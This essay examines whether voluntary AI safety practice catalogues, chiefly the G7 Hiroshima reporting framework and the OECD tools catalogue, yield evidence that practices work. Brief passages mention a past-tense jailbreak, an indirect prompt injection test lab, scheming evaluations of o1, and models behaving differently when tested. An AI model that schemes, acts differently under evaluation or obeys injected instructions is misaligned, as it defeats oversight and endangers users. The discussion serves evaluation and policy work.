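# Can voluntary catalogues of safety practices generate real evidence about what works?

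## Practice catalogues and the evidence needed to say a practice works

Companies that build advanced AI try to prevent accidents and misuse in many ways, such as paying people to attack their models and screening users' requests for signs of danger. Governments and international bodies invite these companies to describe such practices publicly, hoping that others will learn from them. Can these voluntary descriptions show that a practice reduces harm, or only that companies say they use it?

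A *practice catalogue* is a public record of what organisations say they do, usually submitted by the organisations themselves. One example is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which at least 20 AI developers have published accounts of how they manage risk, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A *clearinghouse* reviews studies of practices or programmes against stated rules and publishes a grade for each, as the What Works Clearinghouse does for education in the United States.

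A clearinghouse can reject programmes, unlike a catalogue that prints whatever organisations send in. The National Academies' *Parenting Matters* (2016) reports that one clearinghouse, Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, had reviewed more than 1,300 programmes for young people and found that fewer than 5 per cent met its criteria.

Bengio and colleagues, whose review draws on more than 100 experts, conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world remains limited. They also point out that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, set out plans to develop best practice with companies in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). That work might later inform formal technical standards. If a practice enters a standard because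 many companies reported it, and nobody knows whether it works, it could stay there for a long time.

### Four claims in one entry

A company might submit this entry to a catalogue: "We screen all requests for signs that a user wants help making a biological weapon." A reader might conclude that the filter exists, that it runs as described, that it makes a difference in tests, or that it makes the world safer. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

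The easiest claim to establish is that the filter exists. The catalogue entry is a *self-report*, a statement by an organisation about its own conduct that nobody else has checked. It is still some evidence, since a company caught in a plain public lie has a lot to lose. An outsider who has seen the code or the internal documents can confirm whether the filter exists.

*Verification* means that someone other than the reporter checks whether the filter runs as described. The checker would want logs to measure what share of requests actually passes through the filter, and would ask what happens after an alarm and which staff can switch the filter off. "All requests" might turn out to mean all requests in English through the main website. Such gaps are a realistic concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary AI commitments, which found that companies fulfilled some commitments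 much better than others. They add that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

To show that the filter changes behaviour in tests, somebody has to run the same attacks against the model with and without it. If 40 attacks in 100 succeed without the filter and 10 succeed with it, the filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but that result covers only the attacks tried. According to the research that Bengio and colleagues collect, the results of such exercises vary with the make-up of the attacking team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. In one case, researchers got harmful requests past a model's safety training by putting them in the past tense. We can learn very little from a success rate without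 knowing who attacked and how hard they tried.

The most important claim is that the filter reduces harm, and test results do not establish it. The share of attacks that succeed is a *proxy measure*, something easier to measure that is used to stand in for harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and how they perform in use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A catalogue entry based on those benchmarks would have shown no problem. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

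A filter can also pass a fair test and still prevent no harm, if the people it blocks get the same help from another company's model. And a fall in harm after a company announces a filter does not prove that the company turned it on.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, grades evidence of impact on a five-level scale that Puttick and Ludlow published in 2012. To reach Level 1, an organisation must describe what it does and why it matters "logically, coherently and convincingly". At Level 2, it has data showing a positive change but cannot confirm that it caused the change. Level 3 requires a control or comparison group, Level 4 at least one independent replication, and Level 5 the manuals and procedures to repeat the result consistently. The entry about the filter would sit at Level 1, even if the company expanded it from one sentence to forty pages. Nesta's scale gives a single overall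 level, but AI practices probably need a separate grade for each claim. For example, outsiders may have confirmed that a filter runs on every request although nobody has tested it by attacking it, or a filter may have performed very well in a laboratory but never reached the product.

### Outcomes, comparisons and rates

An *outcome* is the harm or benefit that a practice is meant to change. "We trained 400 staff in incident response" describes the practice itself, while "Incidents now last two hours instead of nine" describes an outcome, or something close to one.

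Even good outcome data don't establish why an outcome changed. Suppose a company counts 50 serious misuse incidents in the year before it adds a filter and 30 in the year after. To estimate how much of that drop is due to the filter, evaluators need the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the filter. Nobody can observe that directly, so they estimate it from a *comparison group* of people, firms or periods that the practice did not affect. The Magenta Book, the UK government's handbook on evaluation, describes such a group as a stand-in for what would have happened to those affected. If a similar company with no filter went from 50 incidents to 32 over the same two years, perhaps because a popular trick for fooling models stopped working, the best estimate is that the filter prevented 2 incidents.

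The conclusion then depends on whether the comparison is fair. In a *randomised trial*, evaluators choose at random who gets the practice. According to UK government guidance on the quality of impact evaluations, this makes systematic differences between the groups unlikely, so evaluators can attribute a difference in outcomes to the practice with some confidence. An AI company could run such a trial by switching on a new safeguard for a random half of its accounts.

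When evaluators cannot randomise, they can use a *quasi-experiment*, which compares the treated group with a group that is similar on factors known to matter, such as size, type of customer and past incidents. The groups may still differ on factors the evaluators did not know about or could not measure. Blueprints gives its "Model" rating only to programmes with two high-quality randomised trials, or one such trial and one quasi-experiment, and requires evidence that the benefit lasted at least a year after the programme ended.

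An *effect size* is the difference a practice makes, expressed on a common scale so that studies can be compared. Researchers often calculate it by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results spread around their average. If a practice improves firms' scores by 5 points and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5.

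A *denominator* is the number of uses, flights, firms or tests by which a count of incidents is divided to give a rate. A company with 12 incidents in one million conversations has a worse record than one with 30 incidents in ten million, because the rates are 12 and 3 per million. If a catalogue lists only the incident counts, the safer company will look more dangerous.

Outcome data are the scarcest kind of evidence about AI practices. Bengio and colleagues write that it is hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk, or how consistently companies apply them, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Counting incidents may never show whether a practice works against the harms that most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, because people hope to see no incidents with or without the practice.

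### How a useless practice earns good reports

Suppose a catalogue did ask for outcomes. It could still go badly wrong, for a reason that has nothing to do with lying.

Suppose many firms adopt a practice that has no effect, and each tracks an incident score on which lower is better. The scores change by chance from one year to the next, and the changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Only the firms whose scores fell send in reports, all of which are accurate.

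Suppose a practice has no effect, the measured changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the catalogue includes only the improvements. The average improvement in the catalogue will be σ × √(2/π). If σ is 10 points, that is 10 × 0.798, or about 8 points. This is an effect size of 0.8, which counts as large by the usual rule of thumb in the social sciences.

Collecting more reports makes things worse here, because the average becomes more precise but stays wrong. With 25 reports, it would fall between about 5.6 and 10.3 points 95 per cent of the time. With 2,500, the range shrinks to between 7.7 and 8.2. A larger sample usually brings the average closer to the truth because lucky and unlucky firms cancel out. In this catalogue the unlucky firms never appear, so the average approaches 8 even though the true figure is 0.

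The same arithmetic applies to practices that do have an effect. The table uses the same chance variation of 10 points and the same assumption that only firms with improved scores report.

| True effect of the practice | Share of adopting firms that report | Average improvement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Makes scores 5 points worse | 31% | 6.4 points |
| None | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Makes scores 5 points better | 69% | 10.1 points |

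A visitor to the catalogue sees only the right-hand column, where a harmful practice looks like a decent one. The true effects span 10 points, but the reported averages span less than 4. The figure in the middle column is more telling, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many firms tried the practice. If 1,000 firms adopted a practice and 310 reported success, the lack of reports from the other 690 is cause for concern.

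This is *selective reporting*: publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. It can also happen within a single entry. A firm that tracks five unrelated measures, each as likely to improve as to worsen by luck, has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one improve, and it can report only that one. Mayo-Wilson, Grant and Supplee (2021), in *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility*, treat missing studies and missing results as threats to reviews of social programmes. As a remedy, they favour *preregistration*, which means publishing, before results are known, what will be measured and how it will be analysed. Outsiders can then notice when a promised result is missing.

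Preregistration does not correct for differences between firms that choose to join a catalogue and firms that don't. Suppose ten firms with large safety teams join and forty firms with small ones do not. The ten all use a certain practice, report all their results, good and bad, and average 2 incidents per million uses. The forty do not use the practice and average 6. The practice may still have had no effect, because the ten firms might have averaged 2 incidents per million before they adopted it. Careful firms take many precautions at once, so their other precautions could explain the lower rate. To separate the effect of the practice from other differences between firms, an evaluator needs random assignment, or at least a comparison with equally careful firms that do not use the practice.

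Both are forms of *selection bias*, error that arises because those who take part or report differ from those who do not. They can be told apart by what the firm knew when it made its choice. If it decided to join before it had any results, the concern is what kind of firm joins, whereas if it waited to see its results, the concern is which results are missing.

Clearinghouses have this problem too, since they can grade only published studies. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues examined ten clearinghouses funded by the US government, mostly as they stood in October 2020. Only two considered whether researchers had registered their studies, and none considered whether researchers had registered an analysis plan. Bridgespan, an American non-profit consultancy, says clearinghouses typically do not list programmes that lacked evidence of effectiveness or are still waiting for review. A programme may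 therefore be missing because reviewers did not find evidence that it works or because they have not reviewed it yet.

### What catalogues are good for

A catalogue without effect data can still be useful. Requiring a randomised trial of every practice before listing it would be a mistake, especially in a field where the practices are a few years old and the systems change every few months.

The simplest use of a catalogue is as a source of ideas. Ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine groups of practices, from testing models for dangerous abilities to checking training data. Officials compiled the list themselves, mixing practices that some companies already used with others that academics and civil society were still considering. They called it a "potential menu", endorsed no particular combination, and conceded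 that some items might be infeasible or undesirable. A list like this saves months of work for a company writing its first safety policy, and it does no harm as long as nobody mistakes it for recommendations.

Catalogues also give people a shared vocabulary, which a field needs before it can compare studies. Two companies may both report "red-teaming", the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, when one means a weekend's work by its own engineers and the other means three months with outside specialists. Nobody can pool their results until both define the term. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted 831 proposed measures from 13 documents into four categories, such as "Technical & Security" and "Transparency & Accountability". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger *AI Risk Mitigations* database classifies 2,206 measures from 47 documents by who should act, at what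 stage and against which risk. The initiative also proposes a standard format for describing a measure.

A record of which practices are common is also useful, but how useful depends on where the entries come from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its database covers what people have proposed in the literature, which doesn't show what organisations do or how well it works. Company submissions come closer to a record of use, but only for the companies that submit. If 18 of 20 submissions mention a practice, it is common among those 20 companies but may be rare in the rest of the industry. A regulator can still use such a record to see when a company lacks something that most of its peers claim to have, and ask why.

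Finally, a catalogue can supply hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", which means stacking several independent safeguards so that one catches what another misses, and they note that several developers' safety frameworks refer to it. Suppose many companies report running two filters, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 1 attack in 100 gets through both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10 in 100 get through and the second filter adds nothing. Researchers can't learn which is true from the catalogue, however many companies report using two filters, but they can learn from it that the question is worth asking. They could then answer it, for the attacks they test, by running each filter alone and then both together.

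## The Hiroshima reports on AI risk management

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. By the end of that year, its members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as looking for risks before releasing a system, publishing what the system can and cannot do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. To monitor how organisations were applying the code, the G7 turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that gathers data and advises governments. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025.

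The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework has two stated aims, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research groups. One is to make companies' risk measures easier to compare. The other is to "contribute to identifying and disseminating good practices", which is difficult because someone has to be able to tell a good practice from a useless one.

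### How the first version worked

Any organisation that developed or deployed advanced AI could report if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Each reporting organisation answered 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how it finds risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about those systems, who inside the organisation is responsible for AI risk, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for society.

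Most of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* were open-ended, and there was no page limit. A typical question was "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" At the end, each organisation ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. Its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can ask for supporting information, which it keeps private, and can delist an organisation for giving inaccurate information. But a journalist, a rival or an employee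 would probably have to find the inaccuracy first.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and its list had grown to 25 by the end of the year. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The reporting organisations included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Of the first 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten.

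### What the OECD concluded

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports, and listed the main findings in a shorter piece, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many organisations said they attacked their own systems to find weaknesses and used AI tools to help look for risks. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds at which they add further safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but use of watermarks and similar technical markers was limited, with larger firms running pilots.

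The finding about watermarks is probably the most reliable of these. Companies have little reason to hide their watermarks, so if few companies report one, few of them probably have one. It makes sense to treat the figures for popular practices as upper limits, because a company that says it red-teams its models, for example, looks responsible, and nobody will check how much of it the company does.

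The OECD was less careful in its press release announcing the analysis, writing that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD, 2025). The reports could support only the weaker claim that leading developers say they are taking such steps. The OECD had not measured any outcomes, including whether the systems became more secure.

Governments have already started to build on these reports. In June 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a guide for organisations that plan to take part, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). It draws on the first-round reports to present their common features and what the ministry called best practices. This helps organisations answering the questionnaire for the first time, but it can also spread untested practices, which the next analyst will then find in more reports.

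### What companies wrote

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we run a hash filter over all image uploads to catch known CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). The statement appears in an answer about working with others to reduce risks. A hash filter compares a digital fingerprint of each image with the fingerprints of images already known to be abusive.

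This is a good entry by the standards of a catalogue, because OpenAI named the measure, its purpose and exactly where it applies. The entry supports the first of the four claims that a reader might take from it, that the filter exists. Because OpenAI wrote "all", anyone with access to the logs could easily check the second claim, that the filter runs as described, but the answer doesn't mention such a check. The answer also doesn't include a test of how often the filter misses known images that have been cropped or recoloured, which would bear on the third claim. It contains no evidence for the fourth claim, that fewer children come to harm.

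OpenAI wrote that "before launching GPT-4o we worked with more than 100 external red teamers". They spoke 45 languages between them, came from 29 countries and had access to versions of the model for several months. This is stronger evidence that the practice exists than a bare statement would be, since more than 100 people could contradict it. But it only describes effort, since a company could hire 100 red teamers, learn of 50 serious weaknesses and fix two. OpenAI referred readers to a separate document about the model for details of the exercise.

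OpenAI also pointed to tests of its o1 model by two outside organisations. METR tested how well the model could act on its own and do AI research, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Readers can look up those results, which is a clear advantage over a self-report. But the tests assessed how dangerous the model might be, not whether any particular safeguard reduced the danger.

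Other answers contain less detail. When asked whether it uses measurements to evaluate risk, OpenAI listed "frequency of flagged outputs, output quality scores, performance deltas across demographics", but gave no values. It answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, a question for which the OECD had requested a yes or a no.

### What the Brookings study found

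Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports that the OECD had published by late November 2025. They also received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups and staff at large AI companies. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey can't show what the wider industry thinks. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail, and awareness is probably lower among people who don't follow such channels. The conclusions about the reports are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the same 24 documents.

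The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of AI systems, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A reader comparing how two companies test their models may therefore find a general policy in one report and a specific test in the other.

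Length was a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its 43-page report was the second longest in Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, filed 10 pages. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less and referred readers to their own published documents. A third of all the reports relied heavily on links. A company can edit or delete a linked page at any time, so a reader in 2028 may not be able to find out what the company was doing in 2025.

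Most organisations also failed to distinguish practices already in use from those they were planning or testing. This is a serious problem for studying the effects of these practices. If a researcher compares companies that report a practice with companies that don't, and a third of the first group haven't started it yet, the practice will look less effective than it is.

Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let an outsider judge how well these worked. Most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were hard to verify. They partly blame the questions, many of which in effect asked whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does. They also point out that the OECD designed the framework to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate their effectiveness. Companies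 can hardly be blamed for leaving out results that nobody requested, but the OECD set out to identify good practices without collecting the information needed to tell which ones are good.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all three give money to Brookings. One of the study's authors has since taken a job at Amazon Web Services. If these ties influenced the study, they would more likely have softened its criticism than sharpened it.

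### Who did not report

Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that helped shape the framework, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had reported. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) list all 17 in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Meta, the French developer Mistral AI and the American data company Databricks are on that list but published no reports in the first round.

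SaferAI, another task force member, is also absent, but it is a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, so it may have had nothing of its own to report. The absence of Meta and Mistral AI is harder to excuse this way, because both build large models and release them for others to download and modify. People who download such a model can try to remove its safeguards. Without these two developers, the catalogue lacks much of the experience that other companies would want to learn from.

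The home-country rule excludes other organisations. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not report. No Chinese developer appears on the OECD's list.

Readers can't tell whether the companies that didn't submit reports are less careful. Meta may do everything that Google does and publish it elsewhere. The selection bias could run in either direction, and nobody can estimate its size from these reports alone.

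### Should anyone rank the reports?

Ema and colleagues, three researchers at Japanese universities, asked 11 of the first 19 reporting companies what they thought of the framework. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four American, and most of the people interviewed had drafted the reports. Many said that they had not understood what information some questions called for, or how much detail to give. The companies also wrote for very different readers, some for governments and international bodies, some for business customers, and others for shareholders or students looking for jobs.

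In June 2025 the researchers held a meeting at the University of Tokyo with officials, academics and most of the interviewees. They showed the participants criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly to the ranking. The OECD's summary of the first round records the same objection, that ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation".

Scoring these reports can discourage companies from disclosing weaknesses. Suppose one company reports that its filter misses 12 per cent of attacks, and another reports only that it has a robust filter. Anyone who deducts marks for known weaknesses will rank the second company higher, and the first will leave the figure out next year. Ema and colleagues came round to a similar view, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They suggested that audits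 might fit better in a separate scheme.

The argument is stronger against some kinds of scoring than others. A scorer could give credit for publishing the 12 per cent figure, regardless of how good it was, and the honest company would then score higher. It is also possible to learn whether a practice works without ranking companies. Clearinghouses such as Blueprints grade programmes, and a similar body could grade AI filters without ranking the companies that use them. But it would need those companies' results, including the bad ones, which they would understandably be nervous about sharing.

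Defenders of the framework have a better case when they point to its effects inside companies. Many of the people whom Ema and colleagues interviewed said that writing the report had made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. The OECD heard the same from participants. If a company writing its report finds that nobody is in charge of responding to incidents, and appoints someone, the report has done some good even if nobody outside reads it. But this evidence comes from the participants themselves, mostly people who had chosen to report and had put in the work. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations in their survey whether reporting had helped change internal policies, but their published findings include no count of the answers.

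Companies can also use the reports to see how others handle the same problem. Salesforce, a business software company that reported in both rounds, has promoted the framework in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* as a way to make AI rules less fragmented. During the pilot of the second version, the OECD estimated that a report would take about three to four hours, although several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that they had struggled to explain the exercise to other departments and coordinate with them.

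Reporting takes few resources and the questions are open-ended, which is much of the reason why a Korean school and Google could both take part, but also why nobody can usefully compare their reports. The OECD could make the reports more comparable by asking everyone for the same specific facts, but each additional fact gives some organisations a reason to stay away, because they lack the staff to collect it, because it doesn't apply to them, or because it would make them look bad. Bogen and colleagues suggest asking different kinds of organisation different questions, and offering a lighter version to those that would struggle with the full one. This would help organisations that can't answer, but would do little about those that don't want to look bad.

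### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has 31 questions, many with several parts, and the OECD marks whether each suits organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems. Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence. Organisations can also name the tools and metrics they use from the OECD's separate catalogue.

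More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the time of the launch, and the OECD (2026) published their names. By the end of November 2026, about 20 of them had reported. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had pledged, but no report from any of them had appeared under version 2.0. Other organisations, including Anthropic, reported without being on the list of pledges. The OECD had published 35 reports under version 2.0 by then. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had returned, and 19 organisations were new.

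Version 2.0 attracted more reports in about six months than the first version did in all of 2025, even though its questions were more specific. This is only weak evidence against the fear that structure drives organisations away, because the OECD had also simplified the form and collected pledges in advance. Recruitment seems to matter a good deal. The first round had nine reports from Japan, which had launched the process, and none from France. The second had ten from France, which held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out. One of those was from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris.

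The OECD originally said that its next analytical review would draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. That review has not appeared, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, gives a later cut-off of 15 January 2027. So far there are two blog posts based on 31 reports. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, illustrates what the tick-boxes can add. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe risk assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach.

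Counts like these were hard to get from the open answers of the first version, and they could direct attention to a neglected practice. But they apply only to the organisations that reported. Suppose 1,000 organisations build or use agents, of which 20 say they have specific practices for identifying the risks, six say they do not, and 974 have not reported. The true share with such practices could be anywhere from 2 to 99 per cent.

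An empty box is also ambiguous. For some questions, such as those on security during testing, the OECD lets organisations describe their approach in general terms instead of going through the list. A company that leaves "network isolation" blank may not use it, or may have given a general description instead.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* still doesn't require evidence of effects. The table compares the information the OECD requests with what a researcher would need.

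| Subject | What the OECD requests | What a researcher would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Whether the organisation uses its own testers, independent ones or both | How many attacks succeeded, with and without each safeguard |
| Incidents | Whether and how the organisation receives, shares and records reports | How many incidents occurred, and in how many uses |
| Metrics | Which metrics the organisation uses | The results |
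| AI agents | Which kinds of control the organisation applies | How often agents caused harm with and without each control |

Organisations can include such figures in their descriptions. The most likely place to find them is probably in the answers to a question about public documents, where organisations say whether they publish summaries of their evaluations and red-teaming, and provide links. A patient researcher could follow the links and collect any results, but the sample would include only results that companies chose to publish from tests they chose to run.

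The OECD made some progress on separating plans from practice. Organisations can now state that they have no controls on their agents. The OECD also invites them to say whether their measures for telling users that they are dealing with AI are still being planned or tested, but it does not ask for this distinction consistently across the form.

Organisations can say that independent testers attacked their systems and whether a government AI safety institute took part, and they can list auditors among the people they work with. But no question covers whether anyone has audited the report itself. Bogen and colleagues had recommended in January 2026 that readers should be able to see which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD could have added this to version 2.0 with one tick-box and a text field, and a company with no audit could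 have left the box empty.

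## Open catalogues of AI tools and practices

Organisations that fill in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form can name tools from a separate public list, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD opened it in 2023 to help people find ways of making AI fair, safe and secure. A "tool" in the catalogue can be almost anything that might help, from software to staff workshops, and anyone can submit one.

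Many of these tools should be easier to test than the practices in the Hiroshima reports. An outsider can't test OpenAI's internal procedures, but anyone can download a free bias checker and run it on data with known biases. If someone did this and published the score next to the entry, the catalogue would contain evidence. Neither the OECD nor the European Commission, which collects examples of AI training, does this. The plans for the Trusted AI Commons, a repository that governments backed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, don't seem to include it either.

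### How a tool gets into the OECD catalogue

Some entries come from the tool's makers or from third parties who know of it. The OECD's software finds others automatically by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular AI projects. It measures popularity by stars, which users award, and forks, which are copies that other programmers make to work on. In one place the OECD gives the cut-off as the top 1 per cent of projects, and in another as the top 10 per cent. ChatGPT then fills in details such as the tool's purpose and intended users, which are then reviewed.

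Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to add new tools and update old ones. It removes any entry that goes two years without an update. This clears out abandoned projects, but it rewards maintenance rather than effectiveness. A flawed tool can stay as long as its owner keeps updating the entry, and a sound checklist that needs no changes could be removed.

Users can also write about their experience with a tool, and the OECD links these "use cases" to the tool's entry. It asks users for guidance, insights and "a general appreciation of the tool". These accounts could help somebody choose between two bias checkers. For example, a user might report that one took a week to install and found two problems in a hiring model. But the user probably wouldn't know how many problems it had missed, and people who gave up on the tool after a day have little reason to write anything.

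### What vetting can mean

The OECD says that its secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". At the foot of the same page, it says that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". On a disclosures page, the OECD adds that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what third parties submit.

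The first two statements are compatible if the staff vet the description and not the tool. They could check that the link works, that the tool relates to trustworthy AI, and that the text isn't an advertisement. The newest entries in the OECD listing from mid-November 2026 fit this reading, since an editor has probably worked on them. Most have the same flat style, and some include caveats that a vendor would be unlikely to volunteer. For example, the summary of a Korean record-keeping product ends with the caveat that the product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance.

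The disclosure is harder to reconcile with the promise to "ensure accuracy". Staff who don't verify what contributors write can catch only implausible statements or ones that contradict the linked page. Their vetting can't show that a tool works, though it may help to show that the tool exists.

The listing from November and an OECD listing from late August 2026 each show 20 entries, and none of the 40 summaries gives a measured result for how well the tool works. One product from June, called LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails, offers "comprehensive assessment" of a language model's weaknesses and "optimal defensive techniques". Its summary doesn't include the number of weaknesses the product finds or the basis for calling the defences optimal.

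A more promising entry is the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, a free test environment for AI assistants that use tools. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, hoping that the assistant will read and obey them. The lab runs five such attacks on three models, with no defence and then with each of four defences, for a total of 75 combinations. It also counts attempts separately from attacks that do harm. This design allows the comparison needed to show that a safeguard makes a difference in tests, but the summary leaves out the results. One sentence about which defence stopped the most attacks would have made it much more useful.

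The catalogue also lists several tools that grade other products. TrustedMCP assigns grades from A to D to the connectors through which AI agents reach outside data. A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, grades how well language models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. The OECD shows no grade of its own for either tool.

### The "faulty fixes"

Checking the tools matters because some popular ones have known problems. In *Risky Analysis*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for the job. Kaye and Dixon counted the whole OECD catalogue as one of the seven, and listed 15 entries in it that used the methods.

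One of the methods is the *four-fifths rule*, which American regulators included in their 1978 hiring guidelines. To apply it, an employer works out what share of each group's applicants it hired, then divides each share by the highest one. If it hired 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the result for women is 38% ÷ 50%, or 0.76. The regulators generally treat anything below 0.8 as evidence that the process disadvantages that group, but they meant this as a starting point for an investigation. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still be a problem, and a larger one may not be.

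Software developers turned the four-fifths rule's 0.8 into a threshold in their code, and people now apply it to decisions that have nothing to do with American hiring. The rule can miss large differences in rejection rates when a system accepts nearly everyone. A hospital might use an AI system to decide which patients receive extra care, and the system might turn down 2 per cent of patients in one group and 10 per cent in another. A tool that applies the rule divides the second group's acceptance rate, 90 per cent, by the first group's, 98 per cent, and gets 0.92. The hospital passes, although patients in the second group are five times as likely to be turned down. It would fail only if the system turned down more than 21.6 per cent of the second group, almost 11 times the rate for the first.

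A tool can also miss discrimination by checking one characteristic at a time, a problem Kaye and Dixon discuss as "fairness gerrymandering". For example, a hiring model might select 70 per cent of Black men and white women but only 30 per cent of white men and Black women. If each group has the same number of applicants, the model selects 50 per cent of men and of women, and 50 per cent of Black and of white applicants. The ratio of selection rates is then a perfect 1.0 for both sex and race, but a Black woman is less than half as likely to be selected as a white woman.

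The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain why an AI system made a particular decision. Both approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which can mislead. LIME also relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same decision can produce different explanations. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the numbers meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. This is a concern for the OECD because it uses popularity to decide which software to import.

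Kaye and Dixon arrived at the figure of 39 per cent by reading documents and published criticism, not by testing the tools, so it isn't a failure rate. They also counted mere mentions. The seven included Singapore's financial regulator, although one of its documents warned that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques "may themselves introduce bias". They also included the US Government Accountability Office because it had mentioned AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that IBM developed, as an example of guidance. The toolkit includes an algorithm whose documentation cites research based on the 80 per cent threshold, but also includes other methods. Two of the 15 entries in the OECD catalogue, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much each piece of training data is worth to a model, which is a different task from explaining its decisions. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers disagree about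 how well the criticised methods work.

More worryingly, they found that these problems are hard to spot. Only one of the 18 tools appeared to name the four-fifths rule directly. Others referred to software by its brand name, so readers had to look up the research behind it to find the rule. An editor who checks only whether a description is accurate and neutral would never notice. Somebody has to examine the method, or test the tool on a case like the hospital's to see whether it gives a warning.

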